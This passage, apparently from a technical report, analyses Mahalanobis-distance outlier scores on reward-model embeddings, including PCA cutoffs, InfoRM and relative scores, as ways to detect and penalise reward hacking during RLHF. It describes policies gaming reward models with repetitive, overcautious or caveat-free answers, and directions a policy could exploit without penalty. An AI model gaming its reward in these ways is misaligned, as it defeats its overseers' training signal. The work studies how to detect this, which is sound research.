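One rule that accounts for the amount of data is to keep only the components whose sample eigenvalues are too large to be noise. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the upper edge of its sample eigenvalues under the Marchenko–Pastur law is (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the dimension and n is the number of samples. An eigenvalue clearly above this edge is evidence that the data vary in that direction by more than noise alone would produce.

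*Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how accurate a Mahalanobis distance is when it is computed from the directions that pass. In its model, each observation is a signal plus noise. The signal varies in only a few directions, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Here the noise variance is 1, τ is the signal's variance along one of its directions, and γ = p/n is at most 1. There are two cases as n and p grow together.

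If τ is at most √γ, the sample eigenvalue ends up at the edge of the noise eigenvalues and the sample eigenvector is at right angles to the true one, so reweighting the sample eigenvalues cannot recover the true direction.

If τ is above √γ, the sample eigenvalue ℓ stands clear of the noise but is too large, and the eigenvector points only partly in the right direction:

ℓ = 1 + τ + γ + γ/τ, and cos² = (τ² − γ)/(τ² + γτ),

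where cos² is the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one.

Suppose there are two observations per dimension, so γ = 0.5, and the signal has variance 2. This exceeds the threshold of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the direction is detectable. Its sample eigenvalue is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75, although the true variance, signal plus noise, is 3. The squared cosine between the sample and true directions is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

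Gavish and colleagues want the distance relative to the signal alone, so the correct weight is 1/τ = 1/2. The naive method subtracts the noise variance from the sample eigenvalue and inverts the result, which gives 1/2.75, or 0.36. Their correction solves the formula for ℓ backwards. With b = ℓ + 1 − γ,

τ = (b + √(b² − 4ℓ))/2 − 1.

Here b is 4.25 and the square root is 1.75, so τ = 6/2 − 1 = 2 and the weight is 1/2, as expected. Eigenvalues at or below the edge get weight zero. Gavish and colleagues prove that, among methods that keep the sample eigenvectors and discard all eigenvalues up to the edge, this one minimises the largest error in the squared distance over all deviations of length 1.

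For this single direction, the correction only reduces the worst error from 0.31 to 0.27, because neither method can fix the tilted eigenvector. The correction matters far more for the noise directions. The naive method keeps every sample eigenvalue above 1, so an eigenvalue of 1.01 gets a weight of 100. The corrected method drops every eigenvalue up to the edge, 2.91.

In one simulation, the data lay near a curved surface in 100 dimensions. With γ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the naive method's average error was 11 times that of the corrected method at one test point and 15 times at another. With as many dimensions as observations and a noise variance of 4, the ratios fell to 3.3 and 1.3.

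An outlier score on embeddings usually divides by the total variance, including noise, so that total is the quantity to estimate. In the example, the true variance along the tilted eigenvector is 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, but the sample eigenvalue is 3.75. A new ordinary response therefore contributes only 2.4/3.75 = 0.64 on average in this direction, while the reference responses contribute almost exactly 1. New responses' contributions are too small here, unlike in low-variance directions, where they are inflated, so a threshold taken from the reference set's own scores in the top directions would flag too few new responses.

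The tilt also moves part of an outlier's deviation out of the span. If a response deviates by 5 along the true signal direction, its squared deviation is 25, of which 17.5 falls along the sample eigenvector and 7.5 outside it. Adding the residual recovers the 7.5, weighted as noise.

With 2,000 responses at p = 4,096, γ is about 2.05. This is outside the range that Gavish and colleagues cover, but in the standard theory the same eigenvalue and eigenvector formulas still hold. The threshold becomes 1.43, so a direction could have 2.4 times the background variance and still be impossible to find.

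Embeddings also fit the model poorly. When their eigenvalues fall off slowly, no clear cutoff separates signal from noise, so the number of components to keep depends on which variance the developer treats as noise. Correlation within preference pairs raises the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues, so a cutoff calculated for independent responses would keep some noise.

### Choosing k on held-out responses

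Held-out responses avoid the need for a noise model. The average score in the top k directions is about k, so a developer cannot compare different values of k by their average scores. The Gaussian loss used to choose a ridge works here as long as it covers the whole space, residual included:

½ [∑ log ℓⱼ + (p − k) log s² + d²ₖ + ‖r‖²/s²].

The developer computes this loss for held-out responses to new prompts and picks the k with the lowest average. Adding a direction lowers the loss only if its variance differs enough from s² to outweigh the error in estimating it. As with a ridge, though, this criterion selects the k that best describes ordinary responses, which may not be the k that best catches outliers.

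A developer who has examples of outliers can directly measure how well the score detects them. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured the false-alarm rate for a range of pretrained image models using only the first k eigenvectors, then only the last k. Some models came close to their best rate with a small k, while others needed most of the eigenvectors. One vision transformer did best using mainly the low-variance eigenvectors. A value of k tuned on one embedding is therefore a poor guide to another, and a team that changes its reward model should choose k again.

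### Which components reveal outliers

The clearest evidence against keeping the top components comes from Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*. They looked for defects in photographs of 15 kinds of product and surface. They took features from EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, and fitted the covariance to flawless examples only, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Then they kept either the components with the most variance or those with the least. The table shows the average AUROC for one layer with 272 features and for the sum of the scores from all nine layers:

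| Components kept | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Top, 99% of variance | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Top, 95% of variance | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Bottom, 1% of variance | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Bottom, 0.1% of variance | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Bottom, 0.01% of variance | 89.6% | 94.0% |

In the single layer, the bottom 0.01% of the variance lay in about 16 components on average. Those components worked better for detecting defects than the top components that held 95% of the variance.

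Including the low-variance components also produced more false alarms at a fixed threshold, which the AUROC does not show. Rippel and colleagues set thresholds from the Gaussian formula, using the smaller EfficientNet-B0 and adding altered copies of the training images. At a threshold meant to flag 4.6% of flawless images, the top components with 99% of the variance flagged 10% of them and caught 71% of the defects; all components flagged 19% and caught 84%; and the components with the bottom 1% of the variance flagged 30% and caught 89%. Without the altered copies, the score on all components flagged 99.8% of flawless images at a threshold meant to flag 0.3%. We would expect this if the smallest variances were underestimated.

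Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, reached a similar conclusion using the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums over only a chosen set of components. Their classifier sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the outliers were pictures of house numbers. The first 9 of 512 components held about 70% of the variance, but a score using only those components had an AUROC of 88.1%. Components 10 to 512 gave 94.1%, slightly more than the 93.9% of the full score. With one mean for all classes, as a reward model would have, the AUROC was 93.9% with or without the first nine components.

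The network had learned to classify images using different directions from the ones that revealed unfamiliar images. A classifier restricted to the first nine components was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512, while one restricted to the remaining components was right only 20.5% of the time.

Research on language models also offers some support. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the most telling anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions of the change in hidden state from one layer to the next. These dimensions are single features, not eigenvectors, and the anomalies are inputs that trigger misbehaviour.

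By contrast, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe outliers that differ from the training data along high-variance directions. They trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions and used those with ink marks as outliers. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Ink colour tended to vary along high-variance components (a rank correlation of 0.47), so the score gave little weight to large changes in colour.

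If that is the reason, a score that uses only the residual should degrade even more when the ink colour changes. In the tests on industrial products, it did so in one of two cases. On pills, the residual score fell from 86.1% to 69.0% when the ink no longer resembled the product, while the Mahalanobis score fell only from 71.9% to 68.7%. On metal nuts, the Mahalanobis score fell more than the residual score. Each test had fewer than 20 defective images, so neither result is strong evidence.

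Kamoi and Kobayashi's "low-variance" group held about 30% of the variance, while *ReMaD* discards at most the last 5%, so their results are compatible if the useful components lie in between. Rippel and colleagues' result does conflict with *ReMaD*, because dropping the last 1% of variance lowered their score by more than three points. The most likely explanation is that the outliers differed. A scratch on an otherwise normal product doesn't change the main content of the picture, while most of *ReMaD*'s outliers show different content. The networks also differed, so this explanation is not certain.

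Whether projection improves detection depends on how much an outlier adds to the score per direction. Suppose the covariance is known exactly and a hacked response adds 40 to the score in the top 100 directions. Ordinary scores over those directions have a standard deviation of √200, about 14, so the response stands out by 2.8 standard deviations. Over all 4,096 directions, the standard deviation is about 90. To stand out by 2.8 standard deviations again, the response must add 256 in total, 216 of it in the other 3,996 directions. If it adds only 100 there, the full score detects it less well than the top 100 directions do, even though most of the signal lies outside them. If the covariance is estimated from few responses, the low-variance directions must add still more, because errors in their weights make ordinary scores vary more.

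### Consequences for preference data

None of these experiments used hacked responses. In a preference dataset, the directions with the most pooled variance probably encode topics, so a score restricted to them would flag a response on a rare topic and miss a hacked response on a common one. PCA also doesn't use the annotators' choices between responses, whereas Miao and colleagues learn their low-dimensional space from those preference labels.

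Hacks may occupy few directions in the embedding. Liu and colleagues found, using legal test pairs, that reward models preferred answers without caveats. For three or four kinds of hack per model, they averaged the shift in the embedding from good to hacked versions, then removed those directions from the reward model's final column of weights. On the kinds of hack they targeted, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good answer rose by 21.1 percentage points on average.

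A developer can use such a shift to test a projection with little computation, by scaling the shift to length 1 and adding up its squared coordinates along the top k eigenvectors. The sum is the fraction of the shift's squared length that lies in their span. For k = 100, a random direction would have about 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length there. The projected score can at least detect that hack if most of the shift lies in the span, but if most lies outside, only the residual can.

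The same sum for the column of reward weights matters even more when the score is used as a penalty. Suppose a part of the reward weight vector, of length a, lies outside the span. The policy can then move an embedding a distance t in that direction, which raises the reward by at without raising the penalty. With a residual penalty of ct²/s², where c is the penalty's weight, the net gain is at − ct²/s², which peaks at t = as²/(2c). A projection without a residual may be good enough for flagging responses after the fact, but as a penalty it leaves p − k directions in which the policy can move embeddings without being penalised.

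## InfoRM: fitting the covariance in a small learned space

InfoRM, the reward model of Miao and colleagues, computes both the reward and the Mahalanobis distance from the same short vector. The policy therefore cannot exploit directions that affect the reward but not the distance, as it could with a PCA projection. The vector's covariance is easy to fit because the vector is short, but the model needs preference pairs to learn the vector.

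### The information bottleneck

InfoRM replaces the usual column of reward weights with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a single linear layer that turns the language model's hidden state into k means mⱼ and k standard deviations σⱼ, where k is 128 or 256. The model then draws a random vector s with entries

sⱼ = mⱼ + σⱼεⱼ,

where each εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder, a small network, computes the reward from s alone.

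Both parts train together with the language model. The loss for a preference pair is the Bradley–Terry loss plus β(KL⁺ + KL⁻), with one KL term for each response:

KL = ½ ∑ⱼ (mⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of s for one response is from a standard Gaussian. An entry of s adds nothing to the divergence if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every response, but then it is pure noise. For the entry to carry information, its mean must shift or its noise must shrink, and either change increases the divergence.

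Suppose an entry has mean 0.9 for half of the responses and −0.9 for the other half, with noise variance 0.19. Its overall variance is still 1, but it adds 0.83 per response to the KL penalty before weighting by β. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best, keeping the entry reduces the total loss only if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by more than 0.17 per pair.

That leaves room for very little information. A model that ignores the responses has a loss of 0.693 and a KL penalty of zero. To do better, a trained model must keep KL⁺ + KL⁻ below 6.9 on average, or about 3.5 per response. This is enough for four entries like the one above, in which case the other 124 would be pure noise, or the model could spread the same information thinly over all 128.

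### Why the covariance is easier to fit

The first advantage is that the covariance has only 8,256 free entries at k = 128, compared with 8.4 million at p = 4,096. The legal reward model with 2,244 pairs would have 35 responses per dimension instead of 1.1.

The second advantage should be more even variances, because the KL term pulls the variance of every entry towards 1. More even variances make shrinkage towards the identity matrix much safer, since the identity is then close to the true covariance, but they don't reduce the inflation of new scores.

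The noise can serve as a ridge term, because the covariance of s equals the covariance of the means plus a diagonal matrix of average noise variances. A developer who computes this sum from the encoder's outputs, without drawing any noise, gets an invertible matrix from any number of responses.

However, the noise also hides outliers. With 128 entries, a hacked response must score about 40 above the average to reach the 1% threshold, which takes a shift of 6.3 standard deviations if only one entry changes. If only four entries carried information and the score used just those, a shift of 3 standard deviations would be enough.

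### Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distance

If the entries of s had equal variances and no correlations, the Mahalanobis distance would rank responses exactly as the Euclidean distance does. Miao and colleagues compared these two distances and the cosine distance on Llama2-7B, with prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Hacked responses formed a separate group under the Mahalanobis distance but overlapped heavily with normal ones under the Euclidean distance. The cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

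So the variances of the responses in this test were probably far from even, and the second advantage may not exist in practice. One possible reason is that the team scored the means without the noise, although their formula includes it, so entries that carry no information would hardly vary. Another is that the KL term acts on the preference data, which may vary more than the supervised model's responses. A developer can check how even the variances are by looking at the eigenvalues of the fitted covariance. The comparison consists of histograms for one language model and one set of prompts, with no AUROC.

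Euclidean distance can still be useful in this space if it is measured from cluster centres. In *InfoRM*, an earlier version of the work, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters and measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the supervised model. Their index is the sum of these distances, weighted by cluster size. On all 16 datasets they tried, it jumped when outliers appeared during training. The index requires no covariance, so it is worth trying when there are too few responses to fit one.

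### The penalty and the outlier share

In the 2025 version, the team fits a mean μ and a covariance Σ to the vectors of the supervised model's responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − γ √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The penalty uses the distance rather than its square, so it is fairly mild. At k = 128, an ordinary response has a distance of about 11.3, and an outlier with a squared distance of 400 has a distance of 20. With the recommended γ = 0.1, the outlier loses only 0.87 more reward than the ordinary response. If the penalty used the squared distance, the outlier would lose 27 more.

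To monitor training, InfoRM computes the probability that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom exceeds each response's squared Mahalanobis distance. The outlier share, called MOP, is the fraction of the policy's responses for which this probability is below 0.01. MOP should start near 1% if the supervised responses are Gaussian and the covariance is accurate, and it should start higher if the reference set is small.

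The team measures the outlier share in InfoRM's space, whichever reward model trains the policy. With an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training when it rose gave better policies than the usual KL penalty, which keeps each token's probability close to the supervised model's. The team also used the outlier share to choose β and γ, since the share rose late in training when either was below 0.1.

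A low outlier share is weak evidence that the penalty prevents hacking, because the penalty directly reduces the distance on which the share is based. Two footnotes also make the method harder to judge:

- Before computing distances, the team applies a "locality-preserving mapping" that makes hacked responses stand out more. They don't specify it. If they fitted it to the hacked responses too, the separation would look better than it would on new ones.
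- They discard supervised responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the rest look more Gaussian. For Gaussian data this is nearly harmless: discarding the farthest 5% at k = 128 lowers the variances by about 1.5%. With real responses it could remove a rare topic altogether, and new responses on that topic would then count as outliers.

The paper doesn't report the number of reference responses, and its formula inverts the covariance without a ridge term. The number of responses matters even at k = 128, because fitting the covariance to only 256 would double the average score of new ordinary responses.

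### Results with and without the penalty

Miao and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference data, and the policies on prompts from the same data, split about evenly between the two kinds. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. For all four language models, hacked responses to prompts from 15 datasets lay much farther from the supervised model's responses than normal ones did.

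These are conspicuous failures. A legal answer that omits its caveats would meet none of the three criteria, so the experiments don't show whether the distance would detect it.

GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost against InfoRM without it, and the rest were ties. PKU-SafeRLHF is another set of safety prompts.

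| Language model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 42.2 / 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 36.4 / 18.2 |

The penalty won in all 16 comparisons. Its lead averaged about 22 points on the two safety sets and 6 on the other two, where some leads are small enough to be due to chance. This fits the team's observation that InfoRM alone still produced some hacked responses to harmful prompts but no obvious ones to helpful prompts. When they trained on two helpful prompts for every harmless one, which makes hacking rarer, the lead on Anthropic-Harmless was only 8.7 points.

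The pattern was the opposite in the comparison with InfoRM plus the usual KL penalty. The distance penalty led by an average of 40 points on Anthropic-Helpful but only 5.5 on Anthropic-Harmless. The KL penalty, which requires no covariance, therefore did nearly as well on the harmful prompts, where hacking was most common. The distance penalty helped mainly by interfering less with the policy's helpfulness.

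### Outliers in ordinary reward models

Outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues first reported this in 2024. The 2025 paper repeats the finding and concludes that the method works only in InfoRM's space. This is the most worrying result in either paper for anyone planning to score raw embeddings.

The evidence, though, is a pair of two-dimensional maps rather than Mahalanobis scores. The team mostly draws such maps with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so a response's position on one is a poor guide to its Mahalanobis score. We therefore can't tell whether a score with a suitable ridge term would find the hacked responses in an ordinary embedding.

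### Tests by other teams

An independent test in 2026 had mixed results. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained InfoRM as a baseline for a reward model of their own. On mathematics it failed badly:

| | Preference pairs ranked correctly | Policy's accuracy, GSM8K and MATH | Policy's accuracy, five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
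| Before reinforcement learning | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |

InfoRM ranked preference pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, so its accuracy on pairs was a poor predictor of the collapse. During training, the predicted rewards and the policy's real accuracy diverged sharply, which is typical of reward hacking. The baseline reward models also tended to give lower scores to longer solutions, and length is the kind of irrelevant feature that a bottleneck should remove.

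On chat data, InfoRM did better. It ranked pairs about as accurately as the ordinary reward model and was more robust to a misleading cue. To create the cue, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. InfoRM's accuracy then fell by 4.0 points on test data from the same source, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model.

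Yang and colleagues describe InfoRM as the bottleneck without the distance penalty, and they were testing it as a competitor to their own method. The collapse is therefore evidence against using the bottleneck alone, not against the penalty. It would be useful to know whether the outlier share would have risen before the policy's accuracy fell.

*IR³* (2026), which also uses InfoRM as a baseline, objects instead that such methods act on all responses without identifying which features the policy exploits.

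### With few preference pairs

Even with few preference pairs, a team could get enough data to estimate the covariance by generating 10,000 unlabelled responses to different prompts from its supervised model. At k = 128, that is 78 responses per dimension.

With a hidden size of 4,096 and k = 128, the encoder has about a million weights, compared with 4,096 in an ordinary reward head, and each preference pair provides at most one bit of information about them. With few pairs, the encoder may discard a feature because no comparison depended on it. This is fairly safe, because a feature that doesn't reach the encoder's output s can't affect the reward.

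Features that the encoder keeps by accident are more dangerous. For example, the chosen responses in a small dataset may happen to sound more confident. The encoder then keeps confidence as a feature, and the reward rises with it. If the supervised model's responses also vary a lot in confidence, the policy's responses can become much more confident before the Mahalanobis distance increases much.

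The published experiments don't cover this situation. The smallest preference set that Miao and colleagues describe, in their 2024 paper, has about 20,000 pairs, nine times as many as the legal model had. A larger reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators. InfoRM did well in this simulation, and the true reward kept rising even when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the simulation tested only the reward model, not the outlier score.

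A team with 1,000 pairs could train the encoder on a large public preference dataset and fit only the mean and covariance to responses from its own domain. No one has tested whether reward hacks in that domain would stand out in the encoder's space. If the team trains on its own pairs instead, it can train two encoders on separate halves of the data, use the same reference responses to fit a covariance for each, and compare which new responses they flag. If the encoders flag mostly different responses, there are too few pairs to learn a reliable space.

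## Relative Mahalanobis scores

InfoRM removes irrelevant directions by training a new embedding. A relative Mahalanobis score keeps the existing embedding and tries to cancel those directions by subtracting the score under a second, broader fit. This has helped on several classifiers. But preference data have no obvious classes, and treating chosen and rejected responses as the two classes gives a score that depends on only one direction.

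### Definition

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative score for classifiers, whose reference data come in K classes. They fit a mean μₖ to each class and one shared covariance Σ to the deviations from the class means. Then they ignore the classes and fit a single mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ to all the data, which serves as the background. With d²ₖ for the score under class k and d²₀ for the score under the background, the relative score is

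minₖ d²ₖ(z) − d²₀(z).

Because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −d²/2 plus a constant, this is a likelihood ratio in disguise:

log pₖ(z) − log p₀(z) = −½(d²ₖ(z) − d²₀(z)) + constant.

A low relative score means z is much more probable under one of the classes than under the background. The score can be negative, so the usual chi-square thresholds don't apply.

### How shared directions cancel

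In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the variance within classes equals the variance of the whole dataset. Both fits then give that direction the same weight, so its contributions cancel, and only directions in which the class means differ affect the score.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The outliers are at −3 and 3 in the first dimension. Each is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its plain score. But the other 1,023 dimensions give the plain scores a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only 83%. The relative score cancels that variation and separates the two groups perfectly.

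Real embeddings showed a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and used photographs of ten other kinds from CIFAR-10 as outliers. The outliers deviated clearly more than ordinary images in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions they looked like ordinary images, yet those directions contributed much of the total score and added noise. Subtracting the background score almost eliminated the contribution of those directions, and the AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. A plain score restricted to the top 76 directions reached 79.7%, but choosing 76 required knowing the outliers.

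One would normally fit a single Gaussian for all classes to a reward model's embeddings, but this reached only 52.9% on this test, barely better than guessing. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, a single mean did as well as class means, but their outliers were house numbers, which look very different from the training images. Outliers that resemble the reference data are much harder to find without classes.

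### Before and after fine-tuning

The relative score helped most on models not yet fine-tuned for the task. This table gives the AUROC for a BERT language model and a vision transformer (ViT), before and after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned them on the ordinary data. CLINC is the set of chatbot requests from the shrinkage experiments, and the genomics test is to detect DNA sequences from unknown kinds of bacteria.

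| Test | Pretrained, plain | Pretrained, relative | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC, BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Genomics, BERT | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

On CLINC, a gain of 16.5 points vanished after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to tell the classes apart, which leaves little for the background to cancel. Genomics was the exception. With a smaller network there, the plain score's AUROC also fell from 66% to 53% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, although the classifier became more accurate. The relative score improved along with the classifier.

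Janiak and colleagues compared the two scores on 21 pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the ordinary data and five sets of outliers. They report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, so lower is better. The relative score lowered the average from 40.4% to 38.3% and did better on 14 of the 21 models. Four models account for the entire average gain, and three of those had not been fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet classes. One of the three, a version of EVA02, improved from 56.5% to 36.7%. But DINOv2, which also had no such fine-tuning, worsened from 33.8% to 41.4%.

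Dividing each embedding by its length worked about as well on average. With normalised embeddings, the plain score averaged 37.6% and the relative score 37.5%, so the subtraction made almost no difference. The subtraction may therefore work partly by cancelling variation in length, which is probably a smaller problem in reward models.

### What are the classes in preference data?

The relative score is useless when there is only one class. The class and the background then have the same mean and covariance, so the score is zero for every response.

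Each preference pair does supply one chosen and one rejected response, which makes two classes of equal size. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be their means, Σ their shared covariance, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋ the difference between the means. The overall mean μ₀ lies halfway between the two, and the spread of the class means adds one term to the background covariance:

Σ₀ = Σ + δδᵀ/4.

Now write u = z − μ₀, t = uᵀΣ⁻¹δ and D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The scores under the two classes are

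d²₊ = uᵀΣ⁻¹u − t + D²/4 and d²₋ = uᵀΣ⁻¹u + t + D²/4,

and the smaller of them is uᵀΣ⁻¹u − |t| + D²/4. For the background, the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse gives

d²₀ = uᵀΣ⁻¹u − t²/(4 + D²).

The term uᵀΣ⁻¹u contains everything about how unusual the response is in general. It appears in both expressions, so it cancels, and the relative score is

D²/4 − |t| + t²/(4 + D²).

The relative score depends on the response only through t, its position along the one direction that best separates chosen from rejected responses, so novelty in the other p − 1 directions has no effect. In the simulation above, moving a point 100 standard deviations along the second dimension would add about 10,000 to its plain score and almost nothing to its relative score.

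Even along that one direction, the score is a poor outlier detector when the classes overlap. Suppose D² = 1, which means that a linear classifier could tell a single chosen response from a single rejected one about 69% of the time. Then t counts standard deviations from the midpoint:

| Position t | Relative score |
|---|---|
| 0, halfway between the classes | 0.25 |
| 0.5, the mean of the chosen responses | −0.20 |
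| 2.5 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5.05 |

A response at t = 4, which looks far more "chosen" than almost anything in the reference set, scores lower than an average response. If the classes are Gaussian, the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses is about 0.236. Almost all the ordinary responses it flags lie within 0.014 of the midpoint, although nothing is wrong with them. Far from the midpoint, it flags a new response only when t is beyond about 5.

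The running example shows the same thing if the variances within each class are 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), and the class means lie 3 apart along (1, 1), so that D² is again 1. Response A, at (3, 3), scores −0.76. Response B, at (2.5, −2.5), has t = 0 and scores 0.25, so the threshold flags it. But a response at the overall mean also scores 0.25, and so would B if it were a hundred times as far out. The threshold flags B because it is halfway between the classes, regardless of its distance from them.

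The direction is also likely to be close to the one that determines the reward, since a reward model learns to separate chosen from rejected responses. The relative score would then depend almost entirely on the reward. As a penalty, it would favour responses near t = 2.5 in this example and leave policy drift in most directions unpenalised.

### Why a ridge does not help

Adding the same ridge term λI to both covariances doesn't change this result. The background covariance becomes (Σ + λI) + δδᵀ/4, so the derivation holds with Σ + λI in place of Σ. The direction and the values of t and D² change, but the relative score still depends on only one direction.

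With few responses, that direction may also arise by chance. When data piling puts all chosen responses at one point along it and all rejected ones at another, the within-class variance along it is zero, so D² grows without limit as λ shrinks. All the reference responses then score close to −1. A new response halfway between the two points scores D²/4, which can be enormous even if the response is ordinary.

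Using different ridges for the two fits stops the cancellation, but not in a useful way. In a direction where both sample variances are zero, the relative score gives a squared deviation the weight 1/λ − 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the background's ridge. With λ = 0.001 and λ₀ = 0.002, the weight is 500. If the two values are swapped, the weight is −500, so responses that deviate more in that direction get lower scores. Applying Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to each fit separately can unintentionally produce such a mismatch.

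### More than two classes

The same algebra explains why the score works better for classifiers. With K classes, a shared covariance and a background fitted to the same data, the relative score depends on at most K − 1 directions. That limit is 99 for CIFAR-100, fairly close to the 120 directions in which Ren and colleagues saw a difference, and 149 for CLINC, which has 150 kinds of request.

A developer could therefore use topics as classes, for example by sorting prompts into 20 subject areas. The score would then depend on the up to 19 directions that distinguish the topics. It might flag a response on an unfamiliar subject, but a hack that looks the same in every topic would probably shift the embedding in a direction that cancels out of the score.

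### A background from a general corpus

The cancellation is exact only because both fits use the same data. Fitting the background to a different, broader corpus avoids it, and a single class is then enough. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this for summarisation and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles. They fitted the foreground to 10,000 of these articles and the background to 10,000 pages from C4, a large collection of English web text. For translation, they used 100,000 sentence pairs per fit, with an embedding of only 512 dimensions.

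They also trained a logistic regression to tell the foreground from the background, and used its output as an outlier score. The table shows AUROCs for embeddings of the input text:

| Outliers | Plain | Relative | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: CNN and Daily Mail articles | 65.1% | 82.8% | 99.7% |
| Summarisation: articles from 38 publications | 79.9% | 93.0% | 95.9% |
| Summarisation: Reddit stories | 97.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
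| Translation: medical texts | 70.4% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Translation: the Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Translation: legal texts | 51.1% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

The relative score improved most over the plain score on outliers that resembled the training data. It improved less on embeddings of the generated summaries, where the plain score already reached 94.4% on CNN and Daily Mail articles and the relative score reached 95.8%. The choice of background data made little difference. In translation, sentences from C4 gave nearly the same results as the original web corpus.

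The relative score failed on legal texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that these shared more single words with the training data than any other test set, which may be why no method detected them. But the relative score did worse than guessing, so subtracting the background score made detection worse. One possible reason is that legal language is also unusual on the web, which raises the background score and lowers the difference.

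A relative score can miss reward hacking because it discounts text that is unusual under both the foreground and background distributions, such as the output of a policy that repeats one phrase for a whole page. In a direction where both distributions have mean zero, with foreground variance a and background variance b, a deviation x contributes x²(1/a − 1/b) to the relative score. If a = 1 and b = 4, a response at x = 5 adds 18.75, compared with 25 in the plain score. If b is 0.5 instead, the same response lowers the relative score by 25.

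If the two fits share one covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the relative score becomes a linear function of z, as in logistic regression. Both methods then measure only whether a response looks more like the web data or the preference data. Logistic regression doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix, which is an advantage when data are few, but it too needs regularisation when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

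### When only the foreground is small

Subtracting a background score cancels variation common to both corpora, but not the sampling errors of two separate reference sets, because those errors are independent.

Suppose the foreground and the background have the same true Gaussian distribution in 128 dimensions, so that the correct relative score is zero for every response. Earlier formulas for the inverse covariance then give the following values for new ordinary responses:

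| Foreground responses | Background responses | Average relative score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 0 | about 46 |
| 256 | Very many | about 132 | about 37 |
| Very many | Very many | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of foreground and background responses, as in Ren, Luo and colleagues' experiments, the inflation of the two scores cancels on average. Individual relative scores are still about as noisy as a plain score from the same 256 responses. A larger background reduces the noise somewhat but leaves an offset of 132. The offset doesn't change the order of the responses, so it is harmless if the threshold comes from held-out responses. There is therefore no reason to discard background data to match a small foreground, unless the threshold is set at zero.

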